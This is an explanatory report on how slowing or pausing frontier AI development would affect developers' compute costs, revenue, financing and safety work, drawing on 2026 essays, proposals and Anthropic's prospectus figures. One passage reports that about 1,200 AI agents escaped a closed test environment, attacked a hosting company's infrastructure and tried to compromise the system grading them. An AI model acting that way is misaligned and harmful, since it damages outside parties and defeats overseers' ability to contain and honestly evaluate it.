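# What slowing frontier AI development would do to AI companies' costs, financing and safety work

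## What does it mean for an AI company to slow down?

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In 2026 the heads of several such companies said publicly that their most capable models were improving too fast for safety work to keep up. They called for a slowdown, in which a developer deliberately improves its most capable models more slowly. In a pause, the developer stops improving them for a time. The effects of either on a company's costs, financing and safety work would depend on which activities it stops.

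### Where the computing power goes, and who pays for it

Nearly everything a frontier developer does runs on compute (specialised chips, the data centres that house them, and electricity). Part of it goes to inference, which is the running of finished models for users and brings in the revenue. Another part goes to capability research, which covers the training of stronger models and the experiments that lead to them. A new model first goes through pretraining, in which it learns from large amounts of text and other data, and then through reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks and software rewards success. The rest goes to safety research, which makes models less likely to cause harm. It includes alignment (getting a model to pursue what its developers intend), interpretability (finding out what happens inside it) and testing. Much the same chips can do all of this work, so a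 company can move compute from one use to another.

Developers pay for compute with revenue from subscriptions and businesses' usage fees, and with money they borrow or raise by selling shares. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, raised $20 billion in a single round, according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, and Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq exchange in November 2026. Developers also rent much of their capacity from hyperscalers, large cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, through compute commitments. These are contracts for future years that often oblige the developer to pay whether or not it uses the capacity, so a developer that cancels a training run may still owe rent on the data centre.

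### The call to slow down

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 people at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other developers published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, that capabilities might then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them, and that competition keeps each company and country from slowing down by itself. They asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development.

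The open letter's signatories asked for a way to slow AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thought this distinction was what allowed so many people to sign, and the comments he collected support his view. Dean Ball of OpenAI did not know whether or when slower development would be necessary, while his colleague Leo Gao wrote that the world had to coordinate a slowdown to survive. By one rough count, which used staff numbers from LinkedIn, the signatories made up 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also signed. OpenAI's corporate statement, quoted in The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*, placed the need for pacing "at some point in the future".

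Amodei reached that point about six weeks later. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) wrote that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly. His first reason was that, since roughly the summer, AI had been advancing drastically faster because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a loop that researchers call recursive self-improvement. His second was an accident at OpenAI in July, when about 1,200 AI agents, models that carry out tasks in software by themselves, escaped a closed test environment. Hundreds of them attacked the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to compromise the system that was grading them, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. The damage was small, but Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a more capable and equally misaligned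 swarm could take over computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of harm.

His proposal is milder than the title of his essay might suggest. He defines pacing as companies taking adequate time to align and safeguard their models, with outside evaluators confirming that they have done so. It does not halt training or technical progress. The first step of his plan, which Anthropic immediately committed to, is to give a team of embedded third-party evaluators roughly the access an employee has. Next, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where there are legal obstacles. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

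Amodei also said that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could "greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong", if developers used it to advance alignment. He thought a slowdown had made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous ones, but current models are strong enough. He claimed that a coordinated slowdown would give developers this time without sacrificing commercial advantage or the US lead in AI, a claim that depends heavily on developers coordinating.

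In July, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said only that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", in a podcast interview quoted in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Now he wrote that he agreed "that we need to pace the frontier", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, and he promised that OpenAI would take in evaluators too. Musk replied only, "Dario is right." Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, as the newsletter writer Alberto reported in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, while President Trump rejected the idea. As Outlook India observed, neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan. Altman's one concrete promise concerned evaluators, who can check a slowdown but don't cause one. That promise has also proved somewhat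 more limited in practice. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, judged that the companies were letting evaluators in but withholding full employee-like access, partly to protect their intellectual property.

On 30 November, Amodei became more specific in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposing five principles for a law, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. He still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

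### The forms a slowdown can take

In a full pause, a developer stops all work that makes its best models stronger, including models that only its own staff use. It keeps selling its existing models. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests a simple way to enforce this: require companies to use compute only to run models for outside customers and leave the rest idle. This rule would also stop safety research that needs compute. The paper favors exempting that research but expects regulators to have trouble telling it from capability research. Some progress would continue during a pause, since engineers could still find cheaper ways to run existing models and companies might stockpile training data for later.

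A company can instead leave a longer gap between models by delaying its next big training run while its researchers continue their experiments. Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. Such a delay probably does little to postpone dangerous capabilities. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate that it pushes them back by a median of two or three days, though he thought the model slightly underestimated the effect. The effect is probably small because methods keep improving during the wait and the later run benefits from them.

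With delayed release, the developer finishes a model and then holds it back from customers. Training and research continue, and staff may use the unreleased model to build the next one. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* does not count this as pacing, because capabilities grow as fast as before. Financially, this is close to the opposite of a research slowdown, because the developer has already paid for the training and now forgoes the revenue. Governments have forced some of these delays. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to split GPT-5.6 into restricted tiers after officials found similar capabilities in it.

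Regulators could instead set minimum shares of compute for certain uses, so that no activity has to stop completely. In the AI Futures Project's example, a company must devote at least 70% of its compute to outside customers and at least 25% to safety research, which leaves at most 5% for capability research. These figures are proposals, and the group also wants developers to disclose how they divide their compute today. To discourage companies from passing off capability research as safety research, the group would make them publish the code and results of their safety research, with limited exceptions. A company that cheated would then pay the full cost of work that also benefited its competitors. The group's projections still assume that safety research will advance capabilities as much as devoting another 5% of compute to capability research would. It suggests starting with a safety minimum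 of about 5%, which would be tolerable even if companies used all of it for capability research, and raising the minimum once the rules seem to work.

Under a lag on the models used for AI research, a developer's researchers may only use older models to help them build the next one. The developer trains and sells new models as before, and its division of compute doesn't change. The AI Futures Project proposes a minimum age of about nine months, so the public would probably get each model before the developer's own capability researchers do. Amodei's version is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period as an experiment, with safety work exempt.

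Lifland estimated that if companies applied the 60-to-90-day wait to every improvement in their models, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The 14-day wait, applied the same way throughout, would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. These estimates are medians of wide distributions. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared the 14-day offer to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour.

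A ceiling on risk limits how dangerous a company's work may be, without setting a particular speed. Outside assessors estimate the work's hazard, which is the chance per month that it causes a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. The government then forbids the company to exceed a set limit. The company must stop anything that would push the estimate over that limit, whether a training run or the internal use of a misbehaving model. It may continue everything else, including capability research for which it can make a strong safety case. The AI Futures Project's illustrative limit is a 1% chance per month of an existential catastrophe. This is far from strict, because three companies that each ran at 1% a month would reach a combined chance of about 40% in seventeen months.

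The group first called such a ceiling its best guess at the ideal system, but warned that the estimates are subjective and that companies would pressure the assessors. By December it had concluded that this was not the right way to pace AI development for now. Lifland favoured caps on the compute used for AI research.

### One company or all, research or use

Any of these measures hurts a developer more if its rivals do not adopt it. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) explains that while a company holds back, its competitors can release a better model and win over customers, investors and the best researchers. So each company may believe that a general slowdown would be safer and still refuse to go first. Axios calls this a prisoner's dilemma, the situation in game theory where each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would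 be better off if both cooperated. When all companies slow by the same amount, none loses customers to a faster rival, but the industry as a whole may still sell less than it would have with better models.

Holland & Knight warns that under the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, a joint slowdown by rival AI companies could look like a deal to restrict output or slow innovation. Existing legal protections cover only part of what the companies would need, which is one reason the proposals so often include a role for government.

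It also matters whether "all" companies includes Chinese ones, because American companies could slow down together without them. The AI Futures Project estimates that the US leads by about four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if the US halted, because Chinese developers learn so much from American models and methods. ChinaTalk similarly estimates that China is six or seven months behind now and would be 13 or 14 months behind if it could not follow the US closely. By the AI Futures Project's estimate, a slowdown by American companies alone would therefore provide about a year of extra time at most. That is the low end of what Amodei hopes for, and a second year would probably require China to slow down too.

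Slowing capability research is also different from reducing the use of AI. Rodriguez notes that many people take "slow down AI" to mean shutting down ChatGPT, but companies could stop building more powerful models tomorrow and keep today's in service. Several proposals would encourage use. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want any pacing to shift resources from the riskiest research to safety and to spreading the benefits of existing AI faster. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* argues that current capabilities could support years of innovation and growth, given enough data centres.

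Slowing capability research affects a developer's finances differently from slowing the use of its models, because research costs money and use brings in revenue. A company that trains less and serves more could, in principle, cut its costs and raise its revenue in the same quarter. How long that lasts depends on how many customers are paying for the current model and how many are paying because they expect a better one.

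## Which costs would a slower pace reduce?

The best evidence of how much a frontier developer would save by slowing down is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus a company must publish before it sells shares to the American public. Anthropic filed it on 26 October and added third-quarter results a week later. Before then, outsiders could mostly only guess at the savings. Research and training use most of the company's compute, but Anthropic has already contracted for most of the chips, so a slower pace would save it much less cash in the first year than its research spending suggests.

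### Anthropic's income and costs

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion, fourteen times what it was a year earlier. Compute and infrastructure cost $8.95 billion, or 55% of revenue, The Indian Express reported. The share was 201% in the first half of 2025. These costs include cloud providers' fees, data-centre rent, equipment leases and energy bills, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026). After other running costs, Anthropic had an operating loss of $693 million, down from $2.14 billion.

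Some of this improvement comes from timing. Anthropic books most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026). It therefore committed to much of its compute spending for early 2026 between mid-2024 and mid-2025, before it knew how fast its sales would grow. When revenue soared, the bill stayed roughly at the contracted level. In the second quarter Anthropic made its first operating profit, of $974 million.

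Demand then exceeded the capacity Anthropic had booked, and in the third quarter the company rented $5.0 billion of compute at short notice, at much higher prices than it pays under its multi-year contracts. It also recorded $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching its employees' donations to charity. Anthropic gave these as the main reasons for its swing to an operating loss of $567 million (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). The company's margin also fell from 19% to 15% on its own adjusted measure, which excludes donations and pay in shares (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

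In the table below, the last column covers three months and the others cover six. "Other operating costs" is the total minus compute. The third-quarter compute figure comes from the research firm Sacra.

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion | $16.96 billion |
| Compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion | $9.86 billion |
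| Compute as a share of revenue | 201% | 55% | 58% |
| Other operating costs | $0.97 billion | $8.03 billion | $7.66 billion |
| Operating loss | $2.14 billion | $0.69 billion | $0.57 billion |

Anthropic also reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but that figure is nearly useless for judging how a slowdown would affect costs. About $72.4 billion came from convertible notes, which are loans that investors can swap for shares, and similar instruments. As Anthropic's valuation rose, the notes gained value, and accounting rules count that gain as a loss to the company, even though it pays out no cash. The same charge was $1 billion in 2023, $5.4 billion in 2024 and $34.3 billion in 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026).

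By the end of September, the 2026 charge on the convertible notes had reached $94.3 billion, out of a net loss of $104 billion. Another $10.4 billion came mainly from the accounting for financing agreements with partners, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026). Over the same nine months, Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used, according to Sacra. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) called the company profitable and considered the notes effectively converted already. While such notes are outstanding, the charge can be misleading, because if investors disliked a slowdown and valued Anthropic less, its net loss would shrink.

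### How the compute divides

Anthropic runs its chips as one shared pool and does not disclose how it decides what to give to training, research and customers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates the split from the cost of revenue, the accounting line for serving paying customers, which was $2.38 billion in the first half. Even if all of that paid for compute, it would account for about 27% of the $8.95 billion compute bill, so at least 73%, or about $6.6 billion, went elsewhere.

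The 73% is calculated correctly, but it includes more than the cost of building new models. Anthropic spent up to $640 million of it on free access to Claude, its family of models. That leaves at least $5.93 billion, or 66% of the bill, for training, research and the company's own use of Claude. The internal use may be large. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its code in September, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), and some of that code presumably keeps existing products running. The $5.93 billion probably also includes safety research, and a company that slowed down for the sake of safety would want to spend more on that. Capability research therefore accounts for an unknown but probably large share of that 66%.

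The share of compute spending that goes to training, research and internal use has also grown. A year earlier, serving paying customers accounted for up to 44% of the spending. Over the following year, the cost of serving them rose about 2.3-fold, while the minimum estimate for those other uses rose about fivefold. Anthropic put most of its additional compute into work that did not bring in revenue directly, even though customers were waiting.

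OpenAI seems to have divided its compute similarly. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI's inputs and costs, estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, of which about $5 billion went to research and development. It also concluded that most of this research compute went to experiments and other development work rather than the final training runs of released models. If that is still true, postponing one big training run would affect a fairly small part of the research budget. A developer would have to run fewer experiments to free up most of the compute.

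The journalist Ed Zitron published OpenAI's accounts for 2025, and the Financial Times verified them. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, lists OpenAI's revenue as $13.07 billion, its costs as $34 billion and its operating loss as $20.92 billion. OpenAI spent $2.60 for each dollar it earned, and close to half of its spending went to Microsoft, its largest compute supplier. Anthropic lost $8.06 billion on revenue of $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Daily Sabah, so it spent even more per dollar earned, about $2.76. That fell to $1.04 in the first half of 2026 because Anthropic's sales grew faster than its costs, without any cut in research.

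### Which bills stop, and when

Anthropic would have saved at least $5.93 billion in the first half of 2026 if it had done no training or research, had not used Claude internally, and had not had to pay for the chips this work occupied. Its operating loss would have become a profit of more than $5.2 billion. In practice, its compute commitments would have obliged it to keep paying for most of those chips. Stopping a training run on such chips makes them available for other work but does not itself save money, so any saving depends on how the company then uses them.

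| Cost | Effect of slower capability research |
|---|---|
| Compute rented at short notice | Falls at once, as rentals lapse |
| Training runs and experiments on contracted chips | Frees the chips at once; the bill falls later, when the company orders less capacity |
| Leases and minimum payments already agreed | No effect until the contracts end |
| Electricity | Falls at once, but only if chips stand idle and the developer pays for power separately |
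| Research staff | Falls later, mostly through slower hiring |
| Inference | No reduction; rises if freed chips serve more customers |
| Partner fees and marketing | No direct reduction; partner fees rise with sales |
| Security and outside evaluation | Likely to rise |

A slower pace would save money soonest on short-term compute. It made up about half of Anthropic's compute bill in the third quarter, and Anthropic bought it because customers wanted more than its long-term capacity could supply. If its researchers had used fewer of the long-term chips, Anthropic could have used the freed chips to serve those customers and rented less. Short-term compute costs more per unit, so moving a dollar's worth of long-term capacity from research to customers would have saved more than a dollar of rent.

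Training, research and internal use cost Anthropic about $3 billion a quarter in the first half of the year. By a rough calculation, moving half that capacity to customers in the third quarter could have saved the company at least $1.5 billion in short-term rent. That would have turned its $567 million operating loss into a profit of about $0.9 billion. This assumes that the research chips were suitable for inference and that Anthropic could have declined the rentals. The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026) reports that the company expects to use even more short-term compute in the near term, so the opportunity would recur.

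Switching off research chips, as the strictest kind of pause would require, would save companies very little. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that energy made up only 2% to 6% of the cost of developing the frontier models it studied. Most of the rest was hardware and staff, which companies would still have to pay for without any extra revenue.

Larger savings come later, when the company would otherwise have received new capacity. Companies order capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so a developer that slowed down in January 2027 and ordered less would see smaller bills from about the first half of 2028. A few contracts allow an earlier exit. For example, Anthropic can leave its agreements with SpaceXAI on 90 days' notice once their initial periods end in early 2027. A short slowdown might end before smaller orders saved any money, and a company that expected to resume at full speed would have little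 reason to order less.

Staff costs would also fall slowly. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, after its headcount grew by about 170% in a year, so it could save by hiring fewer people without dismissing anyone. But a developer would want many of the people who understand capability research for alignment and testing. Staff are also paid partly in shares. Anthropic's adjusted operating profit for the third quarter was about $3.1 billion better than its official result. Donation charges account for $2.0 billion of that difference, and the remaining $1.1 billion or so should be mostly pay in shares. Cutting share-based pay would improve the accounts but would not save the same amount of cash.

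Serving customers cost Anthropic about 15 cents of each dollar of revenue in the first half of the year, and partner fees and marketing cost roughly another 19 cents. Partner fees go to the cloud platforms and resellers that sell Claude on Anthropic's behalf. A company that moved chips from research to serving customers would pay more in partner fees, but it would be willing to if the sales were profitable.

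A slowdown can also add costs. The Indian Express reported that Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model to improve its protection against theft, and better protection itself costs money. So does giving outside evaluators the access they need. These costs are probably small compared with the compute bill, but they start immediately.

### What chips in training could have earned

A chip that is training a model cannot serve customers at the same time. If customers are waiting, the developer loses the revenue it would have earned from them. This opportunity cost never appears in the accounts because no money changes hands. It could be large at Anthropic, which told investors that customer demand has consistently exceeded its available compute.

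Meritz Securities, a South Korean brokerage, estimated this cost for GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model OpenAI released in September 2026. By its estimate, OpenAI gave up at least $1.21 billion in revenue during about ten weeks of training, or roughly $17 million a day. The total is nearly half of OpenAI's average ten-week revenue in 2025, but a smaller share of its revenue in 2026.

A figure of this size seems possible, judging by Anthropic's accounts. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned about $6.80 for every dollar it spent on serving paying customers. At that rate, about $180 million worth of compute would produce $1.21 billion in sales, and a frontier training run could easily use more than that. But the ratio is an average for existing customers, and a developer that suddenly had much more capacity to sell might have to lower its prices to fill it. Competition was already pushing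 prices down. Price cuts on new models and contractual discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue between the second and third quarters, according to Nolan. OpenAI also serves many people for free, and giving them more compute would bring in little or no revenue.

The estimate also assumes that OpenAI could not rent other chips. A developer that can rent replacements during a training run does not have to turn customers away, so training costs it only the rent on those chips. That rent is less than the lost revenue as long as serving customers is profitable. Anthropic did this in the third quarter, when it paid extra for short-term compute. Lost revenue is the right measure only when no spare capacity is available at a price worth paying. Unless that was true for OpenAI for the whole ten weeks, $1.21 billion probably overstates what it lost by using its own chips.

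Even if the estimate is right, a slowdown would not turn all of this money into profit. If OpenAI's sales costs resembled Anthropic's, about a fifth of the additional revenue would go to partner fees and marketing. OpenAI would also lose the sales the new model would have brought.

### Why training gets dearer as each capability gets cheaper

The cost of training a frontier model has risen for years, mainly because developers keep making training runs larger. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. At that rate, if a frontier run costs $100 million today, one three years from now would cost about $1.4 billion.

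Shortages also raise developers' costs. AI chips need large amounts of fast memory, which is in short supply, and new data centres need power and grid connections. In June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees the interstate electricity market in the US, ordered six regional grid operators to justify or reform their rules for connecting data centres and other large users. Developers are taking on part of the cost of these connections. Anthropic promised in February to pay for all the grid upgrades its data centres need, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026). A slowdown by one company would hardly affect memory and power prices, but if all the large developers ordered fewer chips, both should become cheaper for everyone.

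The price of a given AI capability keeps falling. Anthropic said its Opus 5.5 model, released in September, cost customers about 40% less per task than Opus 5, and that Fable 5.1 made typical workloads about 25% cheaper than Fable 5. Both reductions came from a combination of lower prices and greater efficiency, and Anthropic said it had preserved its margins. Training has also become more efficient. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to train a language model to a fixed level of performance had halved about every eight months, a nearly threefold improvement each year.

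The two trends are compatible because developers use more efficient methods to train stronger models. When these methods would let them train last year's model with a third of the compute, they still use at least as much compute as before.

### What waiting would save

A developer willing to wait could train an equally capable model for less. If efficiency improves threefold a year, the cost of training a model of fixed capability after *t* years is today's cost divided by 3 to the power *t*. A run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $577 million in six months and $333 million in a year. Even a six-week delay, the minimum that Anthropic accepted for its next model, would cut the cost to about $880 million. Alternatively, the company could spend the full $1 billion after six weeks and get about 14% more effective compute.

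This saving is easy to overestimate. If the developer has already leased the chips, a more efficient run occupies them for less time but leaves the rent unchanged. The run saves money only if the developer can use the freed time for something worthwhile or give up some rented capacity. The price of compute may also rise. If scarcity made chips 20% more expensive over the year, the $333 million run would cost $400 million. The saving also depends on the developer being satisfied with the model it originally planned. If competitors had built better models by then, it would probably spend the full $1 billion anyway to catch up.

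The calculation also assumes that efficiency improves at the same rate during the slowdown, but much of the progress comes from capability research, in which developers run experiments to find better training methods. Suppose capability research and everything else each improve efficiency by a factor of about 1.73 a year, for a total factor of three. If all capability research stopped for a year, the $1 billion run would still cost about $577 million. If capability research accounted for all of the progress, the run would still cost $1 billion however long the company waited.

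The saving from waiting is largest when one company delays a training run while research continues everywhere else, because it can adopt methods that its competitors publish and benefit from whatever else becomes cheaper in the meantime. The saving is smallest when all developers slow their research, because competitors then have fewer new methods to publish.

Delaying a single training run does little for safety, as Lifland's estimate suggested, because the improvements that make the later run cheaper also bring dangerous capabilities closer. Slowing the research itself would give safety researchers more time, but the developer would then pay more for its next model than the threefold rule implies.

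## How much revenue would a slower company lose?

A developer that slowed alone could lose much of its sales growth within months, because customers can easily move to a better or cheaper model. If all developers slowed together, they would avoid most of that loss, and some might earn more than they do now.

### Why sales depend on a recent model

Anthropic's customers mostly pay based on how much they use its models. The company calls this "pay-for-intelligence" and expects it to bring in most of its revenue for the foreseeable future (Financial Express, *Anthropic IPO prospectus*). Many customers have no long-term contract and can cut their spending at any time (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026, *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement*). Five customers brought in about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so losing one could cost Anthropic around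 5% of its sales.

Usage-based spending can rise very fast. Customers who spent $100 on Claude a year earlier now spend about $900, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. Spending can also fall fast while many of the company's infrastructure costs stay fixed, a risk listed in the prospectus, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Based on averages for the first half of 2026, each dollar of lost sales would reduce Anthropic's profit by about 66 cents, even if the company could cut all the associated serving, partner and marketing costs.

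Anthropic says that each new version of Claude has increased its sales. More than 80% of its revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. That figure probably overstates how much revenue depends on new releases. When Anthropic releases a better model at a similar price, existing customers switch to it, and their spending then counts as new-model revenue even if they would have spent the same on the old one. But the figure suggests that few customers stay with an old model once a better one is available, and the better one could just as well come from a competitor.

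Trailing the leaders can be expensive. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) counted five companies that had been able to spend the billions of dollars a cutting-edge model costs, and judged that three of them, including Meta, were getting little success for the money. But it attributed Meta's failure to dysfunction and leadership changes, so Meta's experience is weak evidence about a leading company that slows down on purpose.

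### How quickly competitors catch up

TechCentral.ie observes that no model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google has stayed on top for long. PitchBook's analyst note *Anthropic* (2026) estimates that a lead on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models, has a half-life of six to 12 months. A developer that waited eight months between models could therefore expect to lose about half its lead, and most leads are small to begin with.

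Epoch AI estimates that open models, which anyone can download and modify, trail closed models by about four months on average. Their developers also charge much less. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, costs half as much as Anthropic's Opus 5.5. In an earlier comparison, Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* listed the Chinese model MiniMax M2.5 at $1.15 per million output tokens (the short pieces of text a model writes), against $25 for Claude Opus 4.6. Silicon Continent argues that such models limit what frontier developers can charge. A developer can charge a premium only for what open models cannot yet do, and that advantage shrinks while its own model stays the same.

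The investment research company Morningstar found that processing a fixed amount of text at a fixed level of performance cost $17 at the end of 2024 and 50 cents in October 2026, according to TechCentral.ie. The price therefore halved about every four months. If a developer kept one model on sale for eight months and had to match this trend, it would end up charging a little over a quarter of the original price and would need about 3.6 times as much usage to earn the same revenue. Some of the decline comes from the frontier developers' own research, so prices would probably fall more slowly if all of them slowed down.

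Companies are already moving work to open models. Enterprise Technology Research surveyed 200 companies in September 2026, according to a Bloomberg Opinion column. Open models handled more than a third of the companies' tokens, up from 23% a year earlier, and respondents expected that share to reach 41% within another year. Companies' forecasts of their own behaviour are not very reliable, but the shift so far is large.

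The survey counted tokens, not dollars. At the prices Silicon Continent compared, a company that sent a third of its tokens to the open model and the rest to Claude would spend only about 2% of its budget on the open model. Closed developers can lose more than 2% of their revenue, though, because they would have charged more for the same tokens. If all the tokens that moved to open models over the year had stayed with closed ones at the same prices, closed developers would have sold about 15% more. The true loss is probably less than that, because companies use more AI when it is cheap.

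Data from Vercel, a platform that routes software developers' requests to different models, shows the same difference between usage and spending. Open models' share of the text processed on the platform rose from 13% in April to more than half in August, yet Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the spending. Vercel's users can switch models unusually easily, so they probably moved to open models sooner than most companies will, but they kept paying for Claude, presumably for the harder work. A developer that slowed down alone could lose this expensive work because it would no longer have the best model for it.

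### Anthropic's slower third quarter

Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter of 2026, down from 144% in the second, Nolan reported. Quarterly revenue rose by $5.4 billion, compared with $6.8 billion the quarter before. This is still very fast, since at 47% a quarter, revenue would be almost five times as large after a year.

Growth may have slowed more sharply within the quarter than these figures show. Sacra estimates that Anthropic's run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $65 billion in July and $80 billion at the end of October. It grew by roughly a third a month until July and about 7% a month after that.

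Mowshowitz attributes the third-quarter slowdown mainly to the models. He writes that people disliked Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, that Anthropic's Fable model had problems over data retention, and that OpenAI's Astra was impressive. He also mentions claims that customers use less AI in the third quarter for seasonal reasons, and he expected growth to pick up again in the fourth. Astra can explain only a small part of the slowdown, because OpenAI did not release it until September.

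Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* raises a possibility more worrying for the company, that demand for its programming tool Claude Code and its other products is nearing saturation. This is hard to reconcile with the $5.0 billion Anthropic spent on short-term compute in the same quarter. A company with little room for demand to grow would be unlikely to pay a premium for more capacity, though Anthropic may have rented some in the hope of faster growth.

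Lower prices had a modest effect on Anthropic's revenue growth. If the company had not lost $600 million to price reductions and discounts, its revenue would have grown by about 52%. Anthropic has also tried to limit distillation, in which other developers use a model's outputs to train their own. Distillers pay for those outputs, so stopping them reduces revenue, but Anthropic has not disclosed by how much, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth*.

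Some of the slowdown in revenue growth was almost unavoidable. Anthropic would have needed $28 billion of revenue in the quarter to grow by 144% again, and it was already short of compute at $17 billion. No one can tell from public figures how much of the rest of the slowdown came from weaker models.

The quarter is also an imperfect guide to a deliberate slowdown, because Anthropic kept releasing models. If Mowshowitz is right, the quarter shows what happens when customers like a company's new models less than a rival's. Anthropic's growth fell by two-thirds, but its total sales still rose. If an established developer fell slightly behind for a few months, its growth would probably slow before its existing revenue fell.

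### Would customers mind waiting?

Many businesses have barely begun to use the models they already pay for. The National's *An AI slowdown could be exactly what businesses need* (2026) cites Stanford's AI Index, in which 88% of organisations said they used AI in at least one business function in 2025, while the use of AI agents was in single digits in almost every function. The Federal Reserve Bank of St Louis found that generative AI accounted for 5.7% of working hours by August 2025. To get more out of AI, companies have to connect models to their data, redesign workflows and train staff, which takes much longer than the few months between models. These figures predate most of Anthropic's growth, so they understate current use, but it still seems right that organisations change slowly.

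If so, a developer could release fewer models, spend less on training, and let its customers catch up. Chris Selland, a lecturer in entrepreneurship quoted in PYMNTS's *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won’t Slow Adoption*, says it makes economic sense to push the frontier only as fast as the market can absorb it. Maya Mikhailov, chief executive of the AI company Savvi AI, told PYMNTS that most enterprise customers "aren't even using the state-of-the-art models".

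Mikhailov's point is about the number of customers, but a few customers provide most of the revenue. PYMNTS also cites Ramp's AI Index, in which the top 1% of businesses account for the vast majority of model companies' enterprise revenue. At Anthropic, about 250 customers each brought in at least $10 million in the year to September, according to Rijo. These heavy users have the most to gain from a better model and the staff to switch quickly. A developer's revenue depends much more on the few customers who care about release timing than on the typical business, which may not mind whether the next Claude arrives in four months or eight.

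There is some evidence that large customers are becoming less likely to leave. Financial Express reported that more than half of Anthropic's customers that spend at least $100,000 a year now use both its developer platform and at least one of its applications, up from about 30% at the end of 2025. PitchBook argues that companies have built Claude Code so deeply into their software pipelines and compliance systems that they would not switch to a competitor with a better model.

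Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, is less sure. He had argued that the profits would go to companies that combine a model with its harness, the software that lets it carry out long tasks. He has wavered, partly because Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told him that Microsoft uses one harness for many models and will rotate between its own, OpenAI's, Anthropic's and open ones. A customer with such a harness can replace Claude without rebuilding much. Bloomberg Opinion reports that Microsoft and Meta have already cut their internal use of Claude in favour of their own systems to save money.

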